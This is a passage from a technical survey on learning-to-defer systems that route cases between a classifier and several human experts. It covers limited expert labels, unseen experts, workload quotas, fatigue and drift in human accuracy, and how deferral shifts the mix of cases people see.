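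One proposed loss is a weighted cross-entropy over N experts, counting the classifier as one of them. Each expert's weight is the number of other experts who are wrong, minus N − 2. With a classifier and one human, each one's weight is therefore 1 when the other is wrong and 0 otherwise. In this two-expert case, the loss is both Bayes-consistent and realizable-consistent under standard conditions.

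With three or more experts, the proofs assume that at most one expert is right on any case. This is a strong assumption for human experts. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, at least two are right on 89.6% of cases. When exactly two of the three are right, the wrong expert has a weight of −1, and the loss falls without limit as that expert's share approaches zero.

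Mao and colleagues simulated three experts who each covered different classes and answered only with labels from those classes, so no two could be right on the same image. These experts fit the assumption much better than doctors in a hospital would. On four image datasets, training with the new loss gave accuracy 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points higher than training with the 2023 loss.

Routers can also neglect experts who are rarely the best choice. If one expert is best on most cases, a router can do fairly well by choosing that expert nearly every time. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* addresses this with a method called MILD, which divides score differences by a separate margin ρ_k for each expert:

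log Σ_i exp( (f_i − f_k) / ρ_k )

Here f_i is the router's score for expert i, and the loss sums these terms over experts k, with more weight on experts whose competitors have high costs. The theory suggests making ρ_k roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of cases that belong to expert k. An expert with 70% of the cases then has a margin about 1.9 times that of an expert with 10%. Ranking the rarer expert too low increases the loss more, because the same score difference is divided by a smaller margin.

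In one test, three simulated experts covered 70%, 20% and 10% of Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The 2023 loss sent only 0.04% of the images to the third expert, while MILD sent 10.07% and lowered the error rate from 34.9% to 33.7%. With pretrained models as the experts, MILD lowered error rates by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points on three other image datasets. None of these experiments used human experts.

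An uneven division of cases is not always a mistake. If one radiologist is the best choice for most films, the optimal rule sends most films to that radiologist, even if that is more than one person has time to read.

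## Few expert labels, unfamiliar experts and limited working time

Experts' time is already scarce during training. The loss functions for deferring to several experts use every expert's answer on every training case, so ten radiologists and 5,000 films require 50,000 readings, in addition to establishing the true labels. If an eleventh radiologist joins, the hospital must collect another 5,000 readings and train the system again.

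### Filling in missing answers

One way to need fewer expert answers is to have a model predict most of them, as Mozannar and Sontag did on CIFAR10H, where they had answers for 5,000 training images. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues use far fewer in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (2023). They first train a network on the true labels, which requires no expert answers, and use it to extract features from each image. A small model then learns to predict from these features whether the expert will be right. It also learns from images without expert answers. When it makes a confident prediction for a slightly altered image, it is trained to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy. The method then fills in each missing answer with the true label if the model predicts that the expert is right, and with a random wrong label otherwise. The completed data works with any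 deferral loss.

One test used CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes merged into 20, and simulated experts who were reliable on 60 or 90 of the original classes. With only 120 expert answers for 40,000 training images, a system trained with the softmax loss was about 99% as accurate as it was with the full set of answers. On chest X-rays, 12 readings by a real radiologist were enough for a similar result.

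Twelve readings seem too few to show where a radiologist goes wrong. A radiologist who is right on 90% of films makes 1.2 mistakes in 12 readings on average, and has a 28% chance of making none. The model's predictions about the real radiologist had an F-score, a combined measure of precision and completeness, of about 0.93. But predicting "right" on every film would score 0.92 for a radiologist with 90% accuracy. The system may therefore have learned little more than that this radiologist is usually right.

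Filling in answers can also bias the estimated expert accuracy. Hemmer and colleagues' method rounds every prediction to right or wrong. In the hospital example with one radiologist, suppose the model learns that the radiologist is usually right on routine and unusual films. It then fills in a correct answer for all of them, which raises the estimated accuracy on both groups to almost 1. The system therefore defers the routine films to the radiologist, although the classifier is better on them. The system's accuracy falls from 0.886 to 0.850 even if it treats the misleading films correctly. Drawing each answer at random, using the predicted probability that the expert is right, would avoid this error.

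Simulating an expert would not help when the expert uses information that the model lacks. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) argues that a model usually cannot simulate such experts accurately, because nobody knows how much weight they give to the extra information.

These errors may affect some patients more than others. Hemmer and colleagues tested three deferral methods on the chest X-rays. With all three, filling in answers widened the accuracy gaps between age groups, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. The gap between men and women shrank with two methods and grew slightly with the third. They see no evidence of a systematic increase in bias, but the consistent result for age is a reason to check for one.

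### Treating missing answers as uncertain

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) uses expectation–maximisation to avoid relying on a single guess for each missing expert answer. The algorithm alternates between estimating unknown quantities and refitting the model to those estimates. The unknowns here are the missing answers and which party the system should choose for each training case.

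Suppose the system gives the classifier a weight of 0.5 and two experts weights of 0.3 and 0.2. On one training case, the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.6, the first expert is right and the second is wrong, so the experts' probabilities for the true label are 1 and 0. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0, which rescale to new weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If an expert has not answered, a separate model of that expert estimates the probability of each possible answer. The algorithm then retrains the router, the classifier and the expert models, and repeats these steps.

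Nguyen and colleagues tested this by deleting answers at random. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage. In the "skipped" column, the system learns only from the experts who answered each case. In the "filled in" column, it uses a version of Hemmer and colleagues' approach.

| Data | Experts | None missing | 70% missing, skipped | 70% missing, filled in | 70% missing, probabilistic |
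|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 simulated | 75.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Colon tissue | 2 people | 89.5 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| Mouse bone | 8 people | 79.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

On the first two datasets, filling in the missing answers worked slightly worse than skipping them. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the simulated experts, who made random mistakes and so did not always treat similar images alike. On the mouse bone images, every method did better with missing answers than with complete ones. The annotators' accuracy differed between the training and test images, and with complete data the system favoured an annotator who had done best on the training images but did less well on the test images.

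The probabilistic method had the best accuracy in all three rows, but it needs a separate network for each expert, which takes a lot of computation when the pool is large. It may also overestimate the accuracy of experts to whom the router already gives a high weight. The method assumes that the true label comes from whichever party the system selects, so its estimates of these experts' missing answers lean towards the true label.

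### Asking one expert per case

A system can also choose which human answers to collect. Charusaie and colleagues designed methods that do this to reduce the number of answers needed for training. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert from a pool about each training case.

For each case, their algorithm picks an expert at random, then randomly decides whether to ask them. It keeps a set of routers that fit the answers so far, and asks more often when the routers' losses for choosing that expert differ widely. It weights each answer by the inverse of the chance of asking for it. With ten experts, if the algorithm asks the one it picked half the time, each answer has a 1 in 20 chance of being requested, so it counts 20 times. On average, this gives the same loss as asking every expert. It avoids the bias of filled-in answers but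 adds noise, because a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the estimate.

On ten datasets, DeSalvo and colleagues' algorithm produced systems about as accurate as those trained on every expert's answers. It generally used 35–40% of the answers with two experts and less than 30% with more. But asking one random expert about each case would reduce the number to 50% with two experts and to about 4% with 26. Most of the reduction therefore comes from asking only one expert, and DeSalvo and colleagues compared their algorithm only with asking every expert. The experts were simulated, one for each class, and each was always right on that class and guessed on the others.

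### Experts who were not in the training data

None of these methods can assess a radiologist who arrives after training. A simple solution is to train the system for an average expert, but this fails to use individual experts' strengths. Suppose half of all radiologists are right on 95% of a group of films and the other half on 55%, while the model is right on 80%. The average radiologist is right on 75%, so the system never defers on these films and is right on 80% of them. If it could identify which kind of radiologist was on duty, it would defer to the better half and be right on 87.5%.

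*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) gives the rejector both the case and a description of the expert. The description comes from a "context set", a small number of past cases with their true labels and the expert's answers. A new radiologist could produce one by reading a few old films before starting a shift.

Tailor and colleagues use the context set in two ways. The first is to train a system for the average expert, then adjust it to the new expert with a few steps of gradient descent. The second is a "neural process", which uses a network to turn each past case into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and passes the result to the rejector. This method is trained on many experts, so it needs no retraining for a new one. A further version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, which helps if a radiologist is poor overall but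 good with films like the current one.

The tests used simulated experts who classified small photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. Each expert was perfect on one to five classes and had the same adjustable level of skill on the others. Half of the experts in the test had not appeared in training. Both versions of the system beat one trained for the average expert, and the version that used a neural process did best. The advantage shrank as the experts' skills became more alike.

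Such experts are easy to tell apart with a context set of 50 photographs, about five from each of ten classes. An expert who is right 19% of the time on a class will almost never get all five right, while a specialist always will. Real experts often differ by less. An expert with 90% accuracy gets all five right 59% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy does so 33% of the time, so five answers are weak evidence of which of the two is on duty.

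When the context set was missing, the neural process assigned nearly 99% of cases to the classifier. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe because the system has no information about the expert, but it is safe only where the classifier does at least as well as a typical expert. They also suggest falling back on a system trained for the average expert, which would be better where the classifier does worse.

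Tailor and colleagues' method needs only a few answers from a new expert, but it still needs many from the experts it trains on. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) fill in missing answers with a single model that uses each expert's context set to predict which of the remaining training images that expert will get right. On CIFAR-10, with 100 answers from each of ten simulated experts, the system reached about 89% accuracy, compared with 85.8% for a system trained for the average expert and 76.3% for the classifier alone. They deliberately kept the classifier small so that deferring would be useful.

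These experts were always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two, so one answer per class would show which classes each expert got right. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs each expert to be always right or always wrong on a given type of image. A radiologist who is right on 88% of the unusual films does not meet this requirement. The method also failed with weak experts. When they were right on only two classes, the system was 0.9 to 3.6 points less accurate than its classifier alone.

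A new expert may also have a mix of skills that nobody in the training data had. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* attributes failures in this situation to networks that tie skills to particular classes. For example, if the radiologists in training who were good at pneumonia were also good at fractures, a network may predict the same of a new radiologist. The proposed architecture treats all classes alike, so renaming them consistently would not change the decision. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* says that an earlier version of this work represented experts by explicit Bayesian estimates of their performance. Such an estimate combines the new expert's record with typical performance. If the typical accuracy is 0.80 and counts as much as ten answers, a radiologist who is right on three of five pneumonia films gets an estimate of (8 + 3)/15 = 0.73.

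A system could also keep learning while it is in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* studies a pool of experts that changes over time. The system finds out only whether the party it chose was right, so it has to try different parties at random to learn about them. The paper guarantees a limit on the average extra loss compared with the best rule. This limit halves when the number of cases grows eightfold, or when it grows only fourfold if the best choice is usually clear. The limit also grows with the total number of experts who have ever been in the pool, so high staff turnover can slow learning.

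### Choosing experts without training

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* presents a conformal method that needs no retraining when new experts are added. The method produces a set of plausible labels for each case and defers the case if the set contains more than one. Among each expert's past cases, it considers those in which both the true label and the expert's answer were in that set, and picks the expert who was right on the largest share of them. The paper calls this share "segregativity". If the set contains melanoma and harmless mole, the method can choose an expert who tells these two apart well, even if that expert's overall record is poor.

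Segregativity can overrate experts because it ignores answers outside the set of classes being compared. Suppose an expert has seen 100 melanomas and moles, was right on 50, confused the two on 10, and called the other 40 something else. The segregativity is 50/60, or 0.83, even though the expert was right on only half the cases.

The table compares the method with the best of four learned systems in each test. The ranges cover three classifiers. The skin lesion experiment used simulated experts. The CIFAR10H experiment used human annotations and added simulated answers to train the learned systems.

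| Data | Method | Answers per expert | System accuracy | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10H | Segregativity | 1,500 | 99.2–99.5% | 49–64% |
| CIFAR10H | Best learned system | 50,000 | 99.6% | 100% |
| Skin lesions | Segregativity | 840 | 89.6–90.8% | 32–39% |
| Skin lesions | Best learned system | 8,000 | 89.2–90.2% | 7–15% |

On the skin lesions, the method needed fewer expert answers during setup but sent the experts at least twice as many cases afterwards. Over time, the extra deferrals could require more answers than the 7,160 the method saved per expert.

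The paper also reports that the method can reduce the number of answers needed per expert by up to 91.3%. This figure comes from CIFAR10H, where a learned system that started with an untrained classifier needed at least 17,196 answers per expert to reliably beat segregativity with 1,500. A learned system that started with the same trained classifier as segregativity needed at least 11,407, so the reduction in that comparison is about 87%.

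Segregativity assumes that an expert is equally good on all cases with the same label. This is a serious problem when there are only two labels. In the hospital example with two radiologists, the set for any uncertain film contains both pneumonia and no pneumonia, so segregativity is each radiologist's overall accuracy. The first radiologist is more accurate (0.835 compared with 0.818) and would therefore get every uncertain film, including the misleading ones. If the system keeps the routine films, its accuracy is 0.871 instead of 0.916. A learned router could recognise the misleading films by their old scars and send them to the second radiologist.

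### When the best expert has no time left

Limits on each expert's time can change who should read a film. Suppose a hospital takes 10 bone films and 10 lung films a day, and two radiologists can each read 10 films a day.

| Films | Model | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bone films | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10 lung films | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The first radiologist is best on every film, so without quotas the optimal rule assigns all 20 to them, for an expected 18.5 correct answers. With a quota of 10, giving the first radiologist the lung films and the second the bone films yields an expected 9.0 + 9.0 = 18.0 correct answers, because the second radiologist is nearly as good as the first on bone films but much worse on lung films. The opposite assignment gives the first radiologist the films they read most accurately, but yields only 9.5 + 6.0 = 15.5.

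One can find this assignment by adding a penalty for choosing the first radiologist. Any penalty between 0.05 and 0.30 makes the second radiologist the better choice for bone films and leaves the lung films with the first. An equal penalty for both radiologists would not do this.

Suitable fees can be hard to find by trial and error. Nguyen and colleagues tried to reach a coverage of 20% on CIFAR-100 by adding a penalty to the training loss, but the classifier kept no cases when the penalty's weight was 1 and all of them when it was 50. Their method sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for each party. After each estimate of who should handle which cases, it finds the closest assignment within these limits. This amounts to multiplying each party's weight by a constant factor, which works like a fee that the algorithm sets automatically.

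Nguyen and colleagues tested equal workloads on colon tissue images. With two pathologists and about half the images left to the classifier, dividing the human work roughly evenly reduced accuracy from 90.13% to 89.69%. With three pathologists, one of whom was 99% accurate, the system without quotas gave this person 46% of all images. An even division reduced accuracy from 97.42% to 96.35%, which means about 40% more errors, though Nguyen and colleagues consider the loss small. On the mouse bone images, equal workloads improved accuracy because they kept the system from relying on the annotator who had looked best in training.

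These results assume that the busiest expert stays just as accurate. Nguyen and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day with 162 readings, compared with an average of 50.

Missing a fraud may also cost a fraud team far more than blocking a legitimate purchase. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) combines unequal error costs with limits on each expert's capacity. To see why these costs and limits interact, suppose a missed fraud costs 10 and a wrongly blocked purchase costs 1. One analyst misses 10% of frauds and blocks 20% of legitimate purchases, while another misses 30% and blocks 5%.

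| Chance of fraud | Careful analyst's expected cost | Lenient analyst's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 2% | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The careful analyst should get the riskier purchases, even though the lenient one makes fewer errors on them (10% compared with 18%). If the careful analyst has little time, the purchases with the largest difference in expected cost should come first.

A limit on coverage is simpler than individual quotas. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier researchers who studied deferring to experts, or combining their answers with a model's, gave too little attention to experts with diverse knowledge when human involvement is costly. They propose a method that limits coverage. By itself, such a limit controls how much work people do in total, but not how they share it. In the example with bone and lung films, a coverage of 50% would allow 10 human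 readings, and the first radiologist would do all of them.

### Waiting for an expert

A daily quota also doesn't account for when cases arrive. Suppose a content moderator can review 10 posts an hour on average, and that arrivals and review times vary randomly. In the standard queueing model, the average time from a post's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(10 − λ) hours, where λ is the average number of posts the system defers per hour. This is 30 minutes at 8 posts an hour, two hours at 9.5, and ten hours at 9.9. All three rates are within the moderator's capacity, but at the highest rate a harmful post could stay online for ten hours or more.

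The penalty for deferring a post should depend on the length of the moderator's queue. If 20 posts are waiting, a new one will wait about two hours. If an hour's delay does as much harm as 0.05 errors, the penalty is at least 0.10, and the system should keep any post on which the moderator's advantage is smaller than that. If the queue were empty, the system could defer the same post with little delay. The penalty should be somewhat higher than the harm from the new post's own delay, because each deferral also delays later posts.

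## Human accuracy that changes over time

A radiologist's accuracy can change during the day as well as from film to film. Let a_t(x) be the probability that the radiologist is right about film x at time t, where t could be the film's position in the day's work. The derivation of the optimal rule goes through as before, for each x and t separately, and only the rejector changes:

r(x, t) = 1 if a_t(x) ≥ max_y η_y(x), and r(x, t) = 0 otherwise

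The classifier does not depend on time t, because a radiologist's fatigue does not affect whether the patient has pneumonia. Mou and colleagues derive this rule and point out that drift changes a decision only if the expert's accuracy crosses the model's confidence at some point.

Suppose the radiologist in the first hospital example is right on 96% of the unusual films in the morning and 80% in the afternoon, which averages to the 0.88 used so far. The model is right on 70%, so the radiologist should read these films all day, and knowing the time doesn't help. Now suppose the radiologist's accuracy is 0.97 for the first three quarters of the day and 0.61 for the last quarter. The average is still 0.88, but the model should read the unusual films in the last quarter. Even with such a large drop, switching to the model raises the system's accuracy only from 0.886 to 0.892, because late unusual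 films make up one film in 16.

With a deferral fee, smaller changes in human accuracy can change whether the system should defer. If the fee is 0.15, the radiologist's advantage of 0.26 in the morning justifies deferring, but the advantage of 0.10 in the afternoon does not.

### Do radiologists get worse during the day?

Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020), in which accuracy seemed to fall within a few hours. Alshabibi and colleagues analysed 197 timed reading assessments. Specificity, the share of normal cases that readers correctly cleared, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 am and 71.70% between 10 am and noon. It was 81.39% between 2 and 4 pm and 73.95% between 4 and 6 pm.

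This is weak evidence of fatigue. The study had as many assessments as radiologists, so it apparently compared different people reading at different times, not the same people as they grew tired. They read test sets in a workshop, and a third of the cases were cancers. Time of day also had no significant effect on how well they found cancers or on a combined measure of accuracy.

In real breast screening, however, readers were found to become more accurate as they worked. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 readers in England who examined mammograms from more than a million women. Over 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, the readers' recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% while their cancer detection rate did not change, which means they raised fewer false alarms. The order of the women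 cannot explain the result, because in one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two readers examined the same women in opposite orders and both recalled fewer as they went on. But these readers chose their own pace and breaks, and people who cannot do so may perform worse.

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* that true and false positives both fell as radiologists in Norway worked through a batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues put the change over the first 100 cases at 0.2 fewer cancers found and 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women. The radiologists therefore made fewer errors in total, but their performance got worse if a missed cancer is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

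Night work provides better evidence of a decline. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) examined clinically important errors by radiology fellows, who are doctors in advanced training. According to AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, 32 fellows read 10,090 scans, and their error rate was 2% by day and 3% by night, rising to 3.7% after midnight. About 69% of the fellows had a higher error rate at night. But *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant increase in errors on evening or night shifts.

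Large drops are also rare among the crowdworkers who labelled CIFAR10H. Mou and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each annotator's 200 answers and found that 18 of 2,571 annotators became more than 10 percentage points less accurate. If every annotator had a constant accuracy of 95%, chance would produce one or two such drops, so some of the decline is probably real, but most annotators hardly changed.

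### A rejector with a memory

In an ordinary deferral network, the deferral score depends only on the current case. Mou and colleagues add a recurrent network that carries forward a summary of earlier cases. It computes each deferral score from this summary, the features of the current image, and whether the expert's last known answer was right. The training loss is the softmax loss summed over a sequence of cases. During training, the network receives whether the expert was right on every case, but in use it receives this only for cases it has deferred and otherwise keeps the last known result.

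They tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three of the 18 annotators. The first annotator was nearly perfect for 120 answers and then got much worse, the second had a short lapse, and the third declined late in the session and partly recovered. Each sequence had 50 images, and the simulated expert's accuracy depended only on position in the sequence, not on the image. The table gives system accuracy in percent.

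| System | Late collapse | Short lapse | Late decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-blind | 90.38 | 91.51 | 93.93 |
| Separate deferral output for each position | 93.83 | 93.52 | 94.86 |
| Recurrent | 93.70 | 93.66 | 94.84 |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 93.34 | 93.62 | 94.80 |

The recurrent system gained 3.32, 2.15 and 0.92 points over the time-blind one. Most of this gain came from learning when the expert tends to be accurate, since withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced it by at most 0.36 points. A system that has a separate deferral output for each position and never receives feedback did about as well.

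Mou and colleagues then replaced the simulated answers with the annotators' real ones. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers. This shows that the method still works when the expert finds some images harder than others. But the drift curves used in training came from the same 200 answers, so the test does not show that a person's pattern repeats from one session to the next. A hospital would need it to repeat, because it would have to learn the pattern from earlier days.

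Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the learned pattern. When the expert's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points for five images, feedback added 0.20 to 0.58 points. When the sequence continued past the 50 positions used in training, the recurrent system sometimes did worse than the time-blind one, by up to 1.58 points. Reusing the last of the separate deferral outputs was safer and beat the time-blind system in every such test.

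One experiment with chest X-rays simulated a radiologist's working week and trained a separate system for each weekday. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen film with a finding gets a higher score than one without it. The average AUROC over 14 findings was 0.792 for the system that ignored time and 0.836 for the recurrent system.

The curve for this drift came from a study that compared residents' preliminary reports with the final reports, which is not a direct measure of accuracy. Mou and colleagues doubled the curve's swings and rescaled it to the accuracy range of three real radiologists, 0.695 to 0.885. The drift was still too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they amplified it further, until accuracy ranged from 0.5 to 1, and called the result a stress test. The experiment shows that the system can follow large swings, but suggests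 that tracking time would have helped little with the more realistic curve.

### Fatigue that depends on workload

A radiologist may tire because of the number of films read, not the time of day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make accuracy a function of n, the number of cases the system has already deferred in the session. After a short warm-up, accuracy falls along an S-shaped curve:

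w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k · (n − n_mid)))

With a peak of 0.95, a floor of 0.60, k = 0.1 and n_mid = 50, accuracy is 0.93 after 20 readings, 0.78 after 50 and 0.62 after 80. Accuracy here depends on how many cases are deferred, regardless of which cases they are.

Deferring a case makes the human less accurate on later ones, so comparing a_t(x) with the model's confidence on each case is no longer optimal. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of the first ten films she reads each day and 60% of the rest. Twenty films arrive in the morning, on which the model is 85% accurate, and ten arrive in the afternoon, on which it is 55% accurate. A case-by-case rule defers ten morning films, for an expected gain of 1.0 correct answers over using the model alone, and all ten afternoon films, for another 0.5. Deferring only the afternoon films gains 4.0, because the radiologist is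 then 95% accurate on the films where the model is weakest.

Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to teach their system, FALCON, when to save the expert's effort. FALCON works through simulated sessions and earns a reward for every correct answer. Its inputs are the current image and the number of cases deferred so far. The training algorithm sets a minimum and a maximum share of cases for the human, and automatically adjusts penalties when the share falls outside that range.

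Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods by average accuracy over all levels of coverage. On CIFAR-100, FALCON scored 74.0% and the best of the other methods scored 71.0%. On three other image datasets, FALCON led by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. The lead grew with the expert's fatigue. When they trained every method on one particular fatigue curve, FALCON led by 0.8 points if the expert stayed accurate and by 5.0 points if the expert tired quickly.

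The humans in these tests were all simulated, and the simulation assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers before the session ends. In one test, the fatigue curve came from an older study in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. But in Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' study, readers in England became more accurate over 200 mammograms. A system trained on the wrong curve would take mammograms away from such readers as they were improving, so a hospital should measure its own radiologists before it adopts a fatigue model.

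### Experts who come and go

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* presents a method for changing pools of experts that does not assume a fatigue curve. The method usually takes the action with the highest score, but on a share of cases it tries an available action at random. In the version with the general guarantee, this share is t^(−1/3) at case t, capped at one half, so it falls to 10% at case 1,000 and 1% at case 1,000,000.

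The random choice includes labels as well as experts, so in a hospital it would sometimes give a patient a random diagnosis. The share of cases decided at random also shrinks over time, which makes late changes in an expert's accuracy hard to notice. With two labels and two radiologists, random choice would send each radiologist only one film in 400 by case 1,000,000.

The paper's guarantee compares the system with the best single linear rule for the whole period. Experts may improve or decline, but the proof assumes that one such rule can always make the best choice from the inputs, which may include the time. An abrupt change that the inputs don't predict would break this assumption. In a test on 100,000 news articles with four topics, three simulated experts changed which topics they knew over time and were not always available. The system's accuracy kept rising during the changes. In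 this test, the system learned from deployment without a drift curve, but the changes were gradual and it kept exploring at a higher rate than the version with the general guarantee.

### When the system stops asking

A system that learns from the expert's record stops deferring if the expert gets worse. It then receives no new results from the expert, so it cannot detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system receives the true label only for deferred cases, and only after the expert has worked through the queue, so a system that stops deferring also stops learning about its own mistakes.

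A system that has stopped deferring to an expert can detect a recovery if it still defers occasionally, but this causes extra errors while the expert is less accurate than the model. Suppose 100 films of one kind arrive each day, and the model is right on 80% of them. The radiologist is normally right on 90%, but drops to 60% for 20 days and then recovers. The system has detected the drop and lets the model read these films, except for a few chosen at random each day as tests for the radiologist. It resumes deferring when the radiologist gets at least 16 of 20 test films right. A recovered radiologist passes this test 96% of the time, and one who is still at 60% passes 5% of the time.

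Each test film during the slump adds 0.20 expected errors. After the recovery, each film that the system keeps instead of deferring adds 0.10 expected errors. The table leaves out the small chance of a misleading test and applies when a new set of 20 starts on the day of the recovery.

| Test films a day | Extra errors during the slump | Days to notice recovery | Extra errors after recovery | Total |
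|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never | 10 a day | No limit |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 98 | 106 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 38 | 58 |
| 10 | 40 | 2 | 18 | 58 |
| 20 | 80 | 1 | 8 | 88 |

About seven test films a day would be best here. If the slump lasted four times as long, the best number would be about half that, because the hospital would have to use test films over more days. Without any tests, the system would exceed the 58 errors in the middle rows within six days of the recovery.

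Deferring a fixed share of cases at random is a crude way to explore. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a bonus that favours asking an expert whose answers might still be worth the fee. The system also learns to correct the experts' numerical answers, so an expert can look bad early on only because the system has not yet learned the correction. The paper compares this system with methods designed for experts whose performance changes. Some give old results less weight, and others start afresh when they detect a change. Giving old results less weight should help the system return to an expert it has stopped asking, because its estimate of that expert becomes less certain and the bonus grows. Change detection cannot do this by itself, since it needs new answers from the expert.

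Test films also work only if the true label arrives in time. If a panel takes a week to settle a diagnosis, the results come too late to detect fatigue that lasts an afternoon, and the system has to rely on patterns from earlier days. For slower changes, the hospital can avoid the extra errors by asking the radiologist to read a few films while using the model's answers for the diagnoses. This still takes the radiologist's time, and the radiologist may read less carefully knowing the answer will not count.

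## How the deferral policy changes human accuracy

The optimal rule assumes that a radiologist's accuracy on a film does not depend on which other films the system defers or on what it shows with the film. Without this assumption, a(x) in the system loss becomes a_r(x), the probability that the radiologist is right about film x when the hospital uses rejector r. One can no longer minimise the loss separately for each film, because deferring one more film can change the radiologist's accuracy on the others, as in the fatigue model that Zhang and colleagues use.

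A radiologist may score lower on deferred films because those films are harder, even though a(x) stays the same for every film. A low score therefore does not show that the deferral rule has changed the radiologist's accuracy. The assumption that the rule leaves a(x) unchanged fails only if the radiologist would answer the same film differently. This could happen because the mix of films has changed, or because the system has shown the radiologist something new, such as its own prediction. An experiment can detect such a change only by giving people the same cases under different conditions.

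### Which classes the system defers

Pesenti and colleagues first examined how deferral changes the mix of cases. They tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays: a confidence rule, a method called compared confidences, and RealizableSurrogate. Only 3.21% of the training films showed a collapsed lung. At a target coverage of 90%, RealizableSurrogate deferred 38.1% of the films with a collapsed lung, the compared confidences method deferred 46%, and the confidence rule deferred 48.3%.

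If collapsed lungs were as rare in the test films as in training, they would make up about 12–16% of the deferred set. The radiologist would see a more even mix than in the hospital as a whole, but most of the films would still not show a collapsed lung.

When a class is rarer in training than in use, it can come to make up most of the deferred set. Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of one class from the training data and retrained. On galaxy images, that class's share of the deferred set rose from 51% to 90% with RealizableSurrogate and from 53% to 91% with the confidence rule, but only from 46% to 67% with compared confidences. On tweets, it rose from about half to about 90% with all three methods.

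### The galaxy experiment

Pesenti and colleagues then tested whether an uneven mix of classes affects people's answers. They asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, without feedback, and told them that a model had deferred all the images. One group saw equal numbers of each class, another saw 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth galaxies, and a third saw the reverse. The images for all three groups came from the same two pools, so differences between the groups cannot be due to harder images.

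| Set of images | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Balanced | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 90% non-smooth | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

(The values 0.78 and 0.65 for non-smooth images are calculated from the other figures.)

People were less accurate on whichever class was more common. On smooth images, the fall in accuracy from 0.72 to 0.62 was statistically significant, but the rise from 0.72 to 0.79 was not.

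People made many more errors in the lopsided sets, but the type of set had no significant main effect on accuracy (p = 0.735) because the statistical model gives both classes equal weight. The average of the two class accuracies is nearly the same in all three sets, at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.72. The interaction between the type of set and the class of the image was significant (p < 0.001), because a lopsided set lowered accuracy on one class and raised it on the other. The system loss, however, gives every case equal weight, and nine out of ten cases in a lopsided set belong to the class on which people do worse.

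If the system defers 10% of all cases, a ten-point fall in human accuracy lowers the system's accuracy by one point. That is a small drop, but in the experiments with neural networks, the choice between loss functions often made a smaller difference.

### Why people did worse on the common class

Psychologists have found that people who search images for rare targets tend to miss them, especially when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. This prevalence effect predicts lower accuracy on the less common class, the opposite of what happened with the galaxies.

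Pesenti and colleagues think the results fit the "test-taker's effect" better. Students who have answered "B" several times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may change an answer because the pattern looks wrong. Someone who expects about as many smooth galaxies as non-smooth ones might do the same.

The share of "smooth" answers supports this explanation because it stayed close to half. The accuracies in the table imply that people answered "smooth" 57% of the time when 90% of the galaxies were smooth, 47% when half were, and 39% when only 10% were. People were right on 65% of the images in the first group, but would have been right on 90% if they had answered "smooth" every time.

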